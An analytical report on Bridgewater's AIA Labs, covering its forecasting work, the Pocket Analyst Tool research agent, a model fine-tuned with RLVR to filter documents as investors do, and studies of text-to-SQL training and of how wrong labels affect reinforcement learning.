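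Entering a live contest would be the obvious way to settle how accurate the forecaster is, but there is no public sign that the lab has done so. ForecastBench opened to outside teams in October 2025, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, lists xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic among the participants. Metaculus had 173 AI systems in its spring 2026 tournament, and Bridgewater is not among the leading entrants it names. The lab could have entered under another name, since ForecastBench allows anonymous entries. Or it may prefer to keep its current forecaster private, because an investment firm gains little by showing competitors how good its predictions are.

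The lab's newest forecasting paper does not settle the question either. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published their method for making forecasts consistent. Yuan works at the lab, Alur at both the lab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the other two authors at MIT. They tested the method themselves on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, comparing it with other ways of correcting the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. Their 9.3% improvement in the Brier score therefore does not show how the method would rank against superforecasters or rival systems.

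The new test's search filter excludes pages updated after the question date as well as those published after it, which addresses the main source of leaks in 2025. The filter still depends on the search service's record of when a page last changed.

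## The Pocket Analyst Tool for Bridgewater's investors

The Pocket Analyst Tool (PAT) is an AI research assistant that AIA Labs built for Bridgewater's own investors. An investor asks a question about markets or economies, and PAT finds the data, writes and runs code to analyze it, and returns a report with charts. Bridgewater (2026) says in *How Bridgewater's AIA Labs Built PAT* that PAT lets investors "complete hours of exploratory research in minutes", but the firm has not published any timings.

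Three members of the lab presented PAT in May 2026: Brendan McManus, who leads its applied AI team, Michael Ran, the project's lead investor, and Santi Weight, its technical lead. They spoke at Interrupt, a conference run by LangChain, which sells software for building AI agents. PAT runs partly on that software, and *Previewing Interrupt 2026* (Weng, 2026) shows that LangChain also uses the conference to promote its products. The fullest written account of the talk, ZenML's *Building PAT* (2026), also comes from a software vendor, though it includes some criticism.

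By the time of the talk, investors had been using PAT for several months, and ZenML reports that hundreds of them used it every day. The team describes research as a cycle in which investors notice an event, ask a question about it, investigate, draw conclusions and add what they learned to the firm's shared knowledge. PAT handles the investigation, which can take a person days or weeks. The lab wants to build separate agents for the other stages. The team also hopes that investors will use PAT to pursue questions they otherwise wouldn't have time for, a benefit that wouldn't show up as time saved.

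### The earlier assistant

Bridgewater began work on a similar tool in 2023. That September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and quoted Jensen as a customer. He said Bridgewater was using Claude to build an "Investment Analyst Assistant" that would draw charts, calculate financial indicators and summarize the results, speeding up the "more mundane, yet still involved" parts of research. Bridgewater used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, and worked with Amazon's AI specialists.

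Linsky said in Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025) that Claude had powered the assistant's first versions, which wrote Python code, made charts and worked through complex analyses "with the precision of a junior analyst". This was a customer's endorsement in a product announcement, and he gave no figures to support it.

The assistant seems to have been less independent than PAT. According to Video Highlight's automatic summary of Linsky's conversation with Amazon, it answered easy questions by matching them with existing answers. For harder ones, it gave a close approximation that an analyst could refine. Linsky also said that the lab had started with Claude because of its general ability, and that Bedrock made it easy to switch models. PAT may have grown out of this assistant, since both turn an investor's question into Python code, but ZenML does not mention a connection.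 It also does not name the language models that PAT uses.

### From a question to a plan

Suppose an investor asks whether the currencies of countries that import a lot of oil tend to fall after oil prices jump. The question is invented, but the steps follow ZenML's account.

The investor talks to a chat agent, which discusses only the investment question and leaves the programming to a separate coding agent. The chat agent asks what counts as a jump, which countries to include and how long to follow their currencies. The team thinks people put too little effort into planning, so it worked hard to teach PAT to ask useful questions. The team also gave the agent Bridgewater's jargon and step-by-step guides to common kinds of analysis. Investors can write some of this material themselves, and the team found they were often better at it than the engineers.

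The result is a detailed plan, which might look like this:

| Task | Output | Tasks it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find when oil rose at least 20% in three months | List of jumps | None |
| 2. Load exchange rates | Monthly rate for each currency | None |
| 3. Sort countries by their oil imports | Heavy importers and others | None |
| 4. Average the currency changes in the six months after each jump | One figure per group for each jump | 1, 2 and 3 |
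| 5. Draw a chart | Chart | 4 |

### Finding the data

Bridgewater's database contains tens of millions of time series, which are sets of figures for successive dates. Some, such as oil prices, come from outside, and the firm calculates others, such as projected inflation. PAT's search starts with a standard method, in which software looks for series whose descriptions resemble the request, ranks them and passes the best matches to a language model.

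However, descriptions can mislead. Two series might both be called "Japan oil imports" when one is in yen and the other in barrels. The team therefore made the search agent look at the numbers before choosing, as a human researcher would. It now checks how often each series is updated, which currency it uses and whether the values are plausible. This raised its accuracy from about 50% to 90%.

At 90% accuracy, an analysis that needs three series would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding all three correctly, assuming the errors are independent. That is up from 13% at the earlier accuracy, but an investor would still need to check the data. The lab has separately trained a model to write database queries, but has not said whether PAT uses it.

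PAT can also search millions of documents, including brokers' research, transcripts of earnings calls and internal emails. In the oil example, it might find a memo about countries that fix their exchange rates to the dollar. Their currencies would barely move whatever happened to oil, so the investor might leave them out.

Each investor has a separate version of PAT, which can use only the information that person is allowed to see. For example, only some investors can see the firm's positions in every market.

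### Writing the code in parallel

The coding agent turns each task into roughly one Python function, which produces one table. The plan specifies every table's columns and meaning in advance, so a language model can write the code for task 4 before the code for tasks 1, 2 and 3 exists. PAT therefore has models write all five functions at the same time. The team says a plan with 20 tasks takes no longer to turn into code than a plan with three.

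It also says that PAT writes code about four times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when both have the same plan and background information. The comparison excludes planning, which the team admits is slow. If planning took ten minutes and PAT cut the coding from four minutes to one, the total would fall by only about a fifth, from 14 minutes to 11.

### Running and checking it

Coding agents usually run their own code, look at the result and choose the next step. They can stray from the task or skip a check. In PAT, an ordinary Python program controls these steps. It reads the code to find which functions depend on which others, and uses those dependencies to set the order. In the example, tasks 1, 2 and 3 can run together, followed by task 4 and then task 5.

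The program runs each function and has a model compare the output with the plan's description. If they don't match, a model edits the code, and the program runs and checks it again. The check is built into the program, so no agent can skip it.

The program also saves intermediate results. If the investor changes the chart's title, only task 5 has to run again. If the investor lowers the threshold for a jump to 15%, tasks 1, 4 and 5 run again, but PAT keeps the exchange rates and country groups. In the team's test, Claude Code reran everything after a small change to a chart, while PAT's second run was almost instant.

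Weight has a background in compilers, programs that translate code predictably from one language to another, and the team wants PAT to translate plans into Python just as reliably. The team reports that two agents given the same plan produce the same code 95% of the time. But a plan in English is never as exact as a computer program, and two agents can make the same mistake. The test also starts from a finished plan, so two investors who asked about oil and currencies could still get different answers if one set the threshold for a jump at 20% and the other at 10%.

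A mistake with exchange rates, for example, could get through. Traders usually quote the yen as yen per dollar but the euro as dollars per euro, so a lower number means a stronger yen but a weaker euro. If the plan specifies only "exchange rate", the code might average the two as though they were quoted the same way. The table would have all the right columns and could easily pass the check.

PAT may also catch such an error before replying, when it reviews its numbers and charts and reworks anything that looks wrong. The investor then gets an interactive report with charts in the same style that Bridgewater's analysts use.

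Any new time series goes into the main database, where people and later PAT analyses can use it like any other series. This saves repeated work, but an undetected error in one series can spread to other research.

### Learning from investors

PAT learns through changes to its instructions and software, while the underlying language model stays the same. Agents read finished conversations in the background, look for mistakes and turn them into tests, which people then check.

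Investors can also teach it directly. Suppose PAT included countries with fixed exchange rates and the investor had to tell it to leave them out. The investor can click a "Teach" button, which starts the following process:

1. An agent reads the conversation and proposes a lesson, which the investor can edit.
2. An agent writes a test that PAT should currently fail, to confirm that the problem is real.
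3. The agent changes PAT's instructions or software until PAT passes.
4. PAT takes its other tests again, to make sure the change has not broken anything else, and the team receives the proposed change for review.

Everyone who later asks a similar question gets the improved version. ZenML points out that the team did not explain what happens when investors disagree about the right method. Shared lessons could also undermine the limits on access, since a lesson from someone who knows the firm's positions might reveal something about them to someone who doesn't, unless the team's review catches it.

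In 2023 Jensen worried that a model trained on Bridgewater's thinking would only repeat the firm's ideas. The lab now deliberately teaches PAT the firm's methods, which makes sense for an assistant because investors can check its work more easily if they recognize the method. But hundreds of people who investigate markets with the same guides may start to think more alike. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* provides some evidence against this, reporting an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 for other funds. Those AI-driven funds presumably use different systems, however, so the finding is weak evidence about colleagues who share one.

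### Pure Alpha's investors and the machine-run fund

Bridgewater says part of the lab's mission is to transform how Pure Alpha conducts research. PAT helps people investigate, but they still choose the questions and decide what the answers mean for the fund. In the AIA Macro fund, by contrast, machine learning is the main basis for investment decisions. Bridgewater expects the boundary between human and artificial intelligence in its research to eventually "dissolve".

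Pure Alpha's returns are little help in judging PAT. PAT had been in use for only several months by May 2026, so most of the fund's exceptional 2025 return probably came before it. Pure Alpha's investors also now work with the lab's AI, so if the fund does better than the AIA Macro fund, that no longer shows that people invest better without AI.

### How well it works

The figures for search accuracy, coding speed and repeatability come from the team's own tests. Bridgewater has not published the tests or said how many cases they included. It also has not said how often PAT's finished reports contain errors, or whether investors reach better conclusions with the tool. Hundreds of investors use PAT daily, which is decent evidence that they find it helpful, although some may use it partly because the firm wants them to.

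Internal tests can overstate how well an agent will work with real users. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), another talk at the same conference, describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft tested a customer service agent on simulated users, and it succeeded 90% of the time. It then did poorly with real customers, who were much less patient and often replied in one or two words. PAT's tests should be more realistic because many come from real conversations. But they cover only mistakes that an investor or a reviewing agent noticed, so they may miss the plausible errors that matter most.

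Bridgewater could settle much of this with a controlled experiment. It could collect 60 recent research questions and have two investors of similar experience answer each one, with one randomly assigned to use PAT and the other a general coding agent, since the realistic alternative in 2026 is a different AI tool. It should time all the work, including planning, checking and corrections, until the investor would be willing to rely on the answer. Senior colleagues would then grade the two reports without knowing which investor used PAT. Some questions should contain known traps, such as the two ways of quoting exchange rates, to measure how many errors reach the reports.

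An experiment of this size could detect a fairly large difference in quality. If PAT made no difference, the graders would prefer its report in about 30 of the 60 pairs, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

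## Training a model to judge documents as Bridgewater's investors do

The Pocket Analyst Tool learns from investors through changes to its instructions. AIA Labs has also trained a language model on investors' judgments about which documents are worth reading. On average across six tasks, the trained model gave the investors' answer 84.7% of the time. The test also included frontier models, which were among the most capable general-purpose models then available. The best of them averaged 78.2% and cost nearly 14 times as much to run.

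The results come from *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, by Su, Zhu and three colleagues at AIA Labs. They published it in June 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company whose training service they used. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company in 2025.

### Six filtering tasks

Bridgewater's investors receive more news, research and email than they can read. The lab wanted software to pick out what deserves their attention, and it tested models on six parts of that job:

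| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Whether an article is relevant to a senior investment professional |
| Central bank documents | Whether a document signals which way interest rates will move |
| Research documents | Whether a document helps answer an investor's question |
| One-off content | Whether a regular report contains new analysis, and on which page that analysis ends |
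| Document truncation | Where the boilerplate (standard repeated text) begins |
| Email truncation | Where the boilerplate begins in an email |

Su and colleagues illustrate the first task with two *Financial Times* articles that both involve geopolitics and finance. An investor would reject the one about Donald Trump insisting that Greenland is his, and keep the one about American shares falling sharply after he threatened new tariffs on China. Investors find such choices easy to make but struggle to explain them.

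The tariff article is easy to judge, since its headline reports the fall in share prices. An article about a small company's first sale of shares to the public is harder, because it is clearly financial news but rarely matters to someone who bets on whole economies.

Accuracy here means the share of documents on which a model's answer matches the investors'. For the three relevance tasks, the lab also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents that a model finds with the share of the documents it marks as relevant that actually are. If only five articles in 100 are relevant, a model that rejects every article is 95% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

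### How far instructions can go

Frontier models averaged about 50% with a prompt that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For articles, they replaced the choice between relevant and irrelevant with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
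|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Su and colleagues compare the first set of scores to a coin flip, which slightly understates the models' performance. Half of the tasks require an exact position in a document, which a model would almost never find by guessing. A model could average 50% by scoring 75% on the relevance tasks and 25% on the others.

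The lab also tried software that searches for better prompts, but this didn't improve accuracy further. The best general model fell just short of the 80% minimum that investors wanted before they would trust a system in their daily work.

Su and colleagues argue that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, and that the most important judgments are often the hardest to express. In their own results, better instructions added between 24 and 32 percentage points, while the trained model beat the best of these results by 6.5 points, which suggests that the experts could put a great deal into words. Some of what the models lacked may also have been office convention, such as whether a disclaimer counts as boilerplate, rather than investment judgment.

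### Cheap labels and expert corrections

Fine-tuning needs many examples with correct answers, and experts' time is expensive. The lab first bought labels from outside vendors whose workers were not investors. Models trained on these labels did poorly. When the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they realized that many of the labels were wrong.

They then used a model to decide which labels Bridgewater's experts should check. They trained it on the vendors' labels and had it answer the same examples. If its answer still differed from the label, either the example was difficult or the label was wrong. They sent only these examples to the experts.

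*Confident Learning* (2019) presents an earlier way to find wrong labels from a model's predictions, which found errors even in a famous set of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed were labeled correctly. A model can often find wrong labels in the same data it was trained on. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), this approach usually worked at least as well as checking each example with a model that had not trained on it, which takes more computation. It did worse on three datasets where the models had memorized the wrong labels, though stopping the training earlier can generally prevent this memorization.

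More seriously, the check misses mistakes the model has learned to make. Suppose vendors label 10,000 articles and get 1,500 wrong, 600 through carelessness and 900 because workers wrongly believed that every small share offering was relevant. The model can't predict the careless errors, so its labels differ from those 600, and also from 400 correct labels on difficult articles. But it easily learns the mistaken rule about share offerings, so its labels match the other 900 errors.

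The experts therefore review 1,000 articles and correct 600. The remaining 9,000 still contain 900 wrong labels, and these errors are consistent, so the model can learn the wrong rule from them. This is a realistic danger. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that people's labeling errors often depend on features of the example, so a network can learn them without memorizing individual examples.

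Giving experts a random sample of the undisputed labels too would be an easy safeguard. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors, enough to expose the problem. Su and colleagues do not mention such a sample. Later that summer, the lab reported that wrong labels matter a lot in this kind of training.

The same errors would do even more harm in the test data. The lab used this procedure to clean the training data and measured the final results on separate documents, defining accuracy as agreement with its investors. This suggests investors labeled the test documents, in which case any mistakes the model learned from vendors have already lowered its score. But if vendors supplied some of the test labels, the trained model could gain points by repeating their mistakes, while a frontier model would lose points for correct answers. A 10% rate of such errors could account for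 the whole 6.5-point lead.

### Rewarding answers that match

The lab trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and train it further. The lab chose it because researchers had already studied how well it responds to fine-tuning.

The training is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model answers a question and gets a reward only if an automatic check finds that its answer matches the correct one, which here is the investor's label. Investors therefore never have to explain their reasoning, and the model can develop its own way of reaching their answer. However, a match doesn't show that the investor was right.

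The lab began with a standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model judges an article eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the right answers and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that article.

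GRPO uses less compute than older methods, which train a second model to estimate how good each answer is. It raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%. That was still lower than the accuracy of every frontier model with an expert prompt, so ordinary fine-tuning would not have been enough.

### Three changes to the training

The lab then made three changes, and measured each one by removing it from the finished recipe.

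| Change | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| One batch per task, in rotation | Batches that mix all the tasks | 12.1% |
| CISPO loss with asymmetric clipping | Standard importance-sampling loss | 10.1% |
| Teacher that improves during training | Teacher that stays the same | 3.1% |

The gains add up to 25.3 percentage points, but the finished model was only 11.2 points more accurate than the GRPO version, so the changes must partly depend on one another. For example, if two changes raise accuracy by ten points together but do nothing separately, removing either one lowers accuracy by ten points, and the same ten-point gain is counted twice.

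**Batches.** A batch is the group of examples that a model learns from in one step. The lab compared three schedules: finishing one task before starting the next, mixing all six tasks in every batch, and rotating through the tasks with one task per batch. Rotating worked best, but Su and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that a model trained on one task after another tends to get worse at the early ones, while in a mixed batch the tasks with the largest or most erratic updates can outweigh the rest.

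**CISPO.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, a model often takes several learning steps from the same set of answers. After the first step the model has changed, so the answers come from a slightly outdated version of it. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by the ratio

r = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

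Suppose a right answer contains the word "However", and the model's probability of writing it there has risen from 1% to 4%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 4, so the word counts four times as much as usual. A few words like this can make training unstable. GRPO normally handles this by ignoring a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. But *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a Chinese reasoning model, reports that this discarded rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders.

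They therefore devised Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), which limits the weight but keeps the word. With a limit of 2, "However" would count twice as much as usual, instead of four times or not at all. "Asymmetric" means that the upper and lower limits are at different distances from 1. *MiniMax-M1*'s developers effectively set only an upper limit. On mathematics problems, CISPO matched a competing algorithm's performance in half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the past year's algorithms.

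The lab's 10.1% gain probably came from limiting extreme weights. CISPO couldn't have helped by restoring discarded words, as it did for MiniMax, because the standard importance-sampling loss uses the full ratio and doesn't discard any.

**The teacher.** In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns whether its whole answer was right but not which part went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess only from wins and losses. On-policy distillation adds something like a coach who grades every move. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The penalty for a token is

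log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 80% and the teacher gave it 20%, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.4. If both gave it the same probability, the penalty is zero.

The teacher is usually a stronger model, but no existing model matched Bridgewater's preferences better than the one in training, so the lab used the student's best earlier version as the teacher. Every 20 steps, the lab tested the student on a validation set, which is a group of examples held back to check progress. If accuracy reached a new high, that version of the student became the new teacher.

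This kind of teacher adds no outside knowledge. It discourages the student from changing too much at once, and the new information comes from the reward for matching the label. A fixed teacher has the same effect at first, but it keeps pulling the student back toward the untrained model, which was right only 44.8% of the time.

### The results

The finished model was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 21.8% for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model. The reduction in errors is

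(21.8 − 15.3) ÷ 21.8 = 29.8%

The trained model would make 153 mistakes in 1,000 decisions instead of 218. It passed the investors' 80% threshold, and the lab considers it accurate enough for daily work.

The type of mistake matters. An irrelevant article wastes a minute, but if the model filters out an important one, an investor may never find out about it. The average also combines judging relevance with finding boilerplate, so it doesn't show whether every task passed 80%.

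*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the study, does not give the number of documents the lab tested. The 6.5-point lead would be borderline statistically significant with 300 documents in total, and very unlikely to be due to luck with a thousand or more.

The trained model cost 13.8 times less to run per task than a frontier model, mainly because it is smaller. That figure excludes the cost of training and the experts' time. If a frontier model cost two cents a document, the trained model would cost about 0.14 cents, and Bridgewater would have to process around 5.4 million documents to recover $100,000 of development costs. It could plausibly do that, since its research assistant searches millions of documents.

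### Whether general models are catching up

Su and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models are hardly better at this work than older ones, especially for the price. They note that GPT-5.4 costs 43% more than GPT-5.2 but is only marginally more accurate.

The trend is less clear in the scores with expert prompts. Claude improved by only 0.8 points in the 16 weeks from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, while GPT improved by 2.4 points in the seven weeks from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. At Claude's pace, a frontier model would take about two and a half years to reach 84.7%, but at GPT's pace it would have done so by early September 2026. Either change could also be mostly chance if the test was small, and a few months of results aren't enough to establish a trend.

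Progress on some of these tasks will probably be slow, because even a more intelligent model has no access to unwritten preferences, just as a brilliant new employee wouldn't know on the first day which emails a manager likes to read. But a better model might infer the preferences from fewer clues. Su and colleagues do not report giving frontier models a few hundred corrected examples before each decision, which would have been a fairer comparison with a model trained on such examples.

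Much stronger general models have come out since the study, but nobody has published their scores on these tasks. Qwen3-235B is also old now. Thinking Machines Lab says in *One Year of Tinker* (2026) that it has added more than 20 models to its training service since October 2025. Bridgewater could train one of them on the same labels, and the result might outperform even a new frontier model that beat Bridgewater's 2026 score.

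### Who gains from the result

The training service, Tinker, runs the hardware while customers supply the data and the training method. It was Thinking Machines Lab's source of revenue in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) named Bridgewater as a customer. In October, Thinking Machines cited financial judgment as one of the areas where customers' models had beaten frontier models. Thinking Machines had an obvious reason to publish a success, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* also notes that the comparison was not independent.

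Bridgewater's incentives are more mixed. It benefits from looking advanced to clients and recruits, but it also has to use the model, so believing inflated results would hurt it. The greater concern is that the published tasks may not be representative. The lab says its trained models also win on many other internal tasks, but it published results for six, using data it could release.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. Outsiders could try the training method on their own documents, but they can't repeat the comparison without Bridgewater's labels and prompts. Press coverage has mostly repeated the lab's figures.

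### The case for a firm's own model

The lab calls its larger aim "differentiated intelligence", meaning models that each suit a particular organization. If every investor rents the same frontier model, the model alone gives none of them an advantage. The Decoder adds that a company giving its most valuable data to a frontier developer may end up competing with a product built on that data.

Training through Tinker reduces that risk but still requires trusting an outside company, Thinking Machines Lab, because the work runs on its infrastructure. The company says that customers own their content and that it never trains on that content.

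Other companies are taking a similar approach. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* reports that a model Mastercard trained on its own transactions outperformed standard methods at recognizing unusual but legitimate purchases. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), more companies want open-weight models because these cost less and are easier to adapt to their own needs.

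Bridgewater's labels record only what its investors thought was worth reading, whereas Mastercard can eventually learn whether a purchase was fraudulent. The lab has not tested whether the chosen documents led to better investments. A model that copies the investors' choices will also repeat their oversights, and it may become outdated when their interests change. For example, if the dispute over Greenland led to tariffs on European goods, investors would immediately start reading about Greenland, but the model might keep hiding those articles until someone corrected it.

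## Research on training models: database queries, wrong labels and unseen data

In summer 2026, AIA Labs published three studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method used to train its document-filtering model. In RLVR, a model tries answers and earns a reward when an automatic check finds them right. One study produced a model that turns questions into database queries about as accurately as people do. Another found that wrong labels harm RLVR more than some earlier researchers had claimed. The third calculated how far a trained model's accuracy can fall from its training questions to new ones from the same source.

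Much of the work took place at the University of Illinois, with funding from the lab. Yuxuan Zhu, who is based at the university, and Daniel Kang, who works at both the university and the lab, co-wrote all three papers. The researchers used public data and released their code, whereas the document-filtering study relies on Bridgewater's private labels.

### Turning a question into a query

Companies keep much of their data in relational databases, which are sets of linked tables that people search with a language called SQL. Text-to-SQL software writes the query from an ordinary question. One example in Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* asks how much a customer named Lucas Wyldbore spends on an average book order. If a table lists every book he has bought, with its price and order number, a simplified query would be:

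```
SELECT AVG(total)
FROM (SELECT order_id, SUM(price) AS total
      FROM books_sold
      WHERE customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore'
      GROUP BY order_id)
```

This adds up the prices in each order and then averages the totals. If he bought books for $10 and $20 in one order and a single $30 book in another, both orders total $30, so the answer is $30. A query that averaged the three book prices would incorrectly return $20.

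Zhu and Choi, with Kang and Tengjun Jin, trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write such queries (*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, 2026). The model can try out queries on the database before it answers, with a limit of five turns.

The training examples came from BIRD, a public collection of questions about databases. Each question has a reference query, and some have background notes that explain terms. Zhu and Choi picked about 2,500 examples at random and had experts check every one. One expert looked for errors before reading a report by OpenAI's o3 model, and another then checked the corrections. About 16% of the first corrections failed that check, and some examples needed four rounds.

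The experts found at least one error in 61% of the examples, and in 52% the reference query was wrong. For instance, one question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its query counted tweets with more than 10.

When o3 reported an error, it was right 91% of the time, but it found only about a quarter of the errors. This is a reason for caution about the document-filtering model, because the lab also used a model, though in a different way, to choose which labels its experts should check.

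### A stricter reward

The usual reward for text-to-SQL is 1 if a query returns the same result as the reference query and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong query can be rewarded. In the database used for training, each of Wyldbore's orders contained only one book, so the careless query gave the right answer and earned the full reward. In a trial run, an average of 32.8% of rewarded queries were wrong in this way.

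To catch them, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL, a program that checks whether two queries would give the same result on every small database, not only the one at hand. If VeriEQL finds a difference, the reward drops from 1 to 0.8. They kept most of the reward because VeriEQL can't handle every query. Even this small cut matters because training compares answers to the same question with one another. If half the answers earn 1 and the other half 0.8, the GRPO formula gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

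The model also tended to ignore the background notes. One note defined "sodium-free" recipes as having zero sodium, but the model included recipes with less than 5. Zhu and Choi therefore made it list each note's requirements and check its query against them, and penalized it by 0.1 if it skipped this. In small trials, the share of failures caused by ignored notes fell from 8 in 33 to 1 in 23.

### Accuracy and cost

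The test has 498 BIRD questions with corrected reference queries. One version also corrects the questions and notes, while the other keeps their original, sometimes ambiguous wording. OpenSearch and GenaSQL, the best earlier open-source systems in the comparison, split the work into several steps and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for this test.

| System | Corrected questions | Original questions | Cost per question |
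|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Kimi-K2.6, one attempt | 93.8% | 91.4% | $0.035 |
| Trained Kimi-K2.6, vote among 16 attempts | 94.2% | 93.0% | $0.56 |
| OpenSearch | 88.2% | 82.9% | $0.056 |
| GenaSQL | 84.9% | 81.7% | $0.063 |

According to Thinking Machines, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can score in the mid-80s, and the trained model costs 12% to 15% as much. It is not clear whether that refers to one attempt or 16.

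Thinking Machines says the trained model is the first system to exceed the human score of 92.96%. The model scored 92.97% with 16 attempts on the original questions. That lead of 0.01 points is a twentieth of one question, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. A bigger problem is that the human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions. The model is at about human level only if the two sets are equally hard and their labels equally reliable.

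Zhu and Choi report no score for their model on BIRD's public leaderboard, which would allow a more direct comparison. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Google's system led the leaderboard with 80.04%, and Thinking Machines puts the best score in August 2026 at 82%.

The test may also favor their model because the same four researchers made the final corrections to the test's reference queries. Their rules about ties, duplicates and missing values therefore shaped both the training examples and the test, while other systems had to guess them. These shared rules don't explain all of the gains, however. On Spider2, a harder benchmark that other researchers made, another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 12 to 14 points higher in accuracy when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on BIRD's original ones.

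But Qwen3-235B correctly answered only 37% of the questions on the version of Spider2 that uses the kind of SQL it was trained on. Real company databases can be harder still, since Thinking Machines notes that they may have millions of columns. The lab has not published a test of the query model on Bridgewater's own database.

Zhu and Choi examined 64 failures and blamed 44 of them on ambiguous questions. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county. A model that writes queries for investors would do better to ask which they meant, as the Pocket Analyst Tool does when it plans an analysis.

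Most of the improvement came from correcting the examples. These are the scores on the original questions with one attempt, some of them calculated from the differences that Zhu and Choi report:

| Version of Kimi-K2.6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 81% |
| Trained on BIRD's original examples | about 74% |
| Trained on corrected examples, usual reward | 88.6% |
| Trained on corrected examples, stricter reward | 91.4% |

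Although there were almost four times as many original examples, training on them made the model worse than no training at all because it learned their mistakes. In a related test, a model trained on uncorrected examples removed duplicates in only 5 of the 30 queries that needed it.

### The claim that wrong labels hardly matter

Other researchers had been much more optimistic about wrong labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random or incorrect rewards improved a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. When trained on labels that were supposedly all wrong, the model scored within five points of the same model trained on correct ones. If that were generally true, companies could save most of the cost of careful labeling.

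Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the labels behind this result. Shao and colleagues had collected answers from the model and kept those that an automatic check marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several correct answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the check failed to recognize the key's answer when it was written in a different format.

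The researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, and used a mathematical checker and GPT-5 to find supposedly wrong labels that matched one of those answers. They improved the procedure until people found no mistakes in a sample of 100. The final procedure removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 problems whose labels really were wrong.

Zhu and Kang trained the same model with different shares of wrong labels and tested it on five sets of competition problems, including MATH-500. The losses below are relative to training on correct labels.

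| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | about 3 to 7 points, depending on the test and algorithm |
| 100% | 9.8 points |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and Zhu and Kang found no share that was harmless. The model also wrote shorter answers when trained with wrong labels. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school contest, its answers averaged 1,343 tokens with correct labels and 932 with wrong ones.

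"Destructive" seems too strong a word for a loss of 1.5 points when one label in ten is wrong, but real errors can do more damage. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 BIRD examples, of which 62% had errors, and trained five models on each version. The models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected version.

### Remedies that failed

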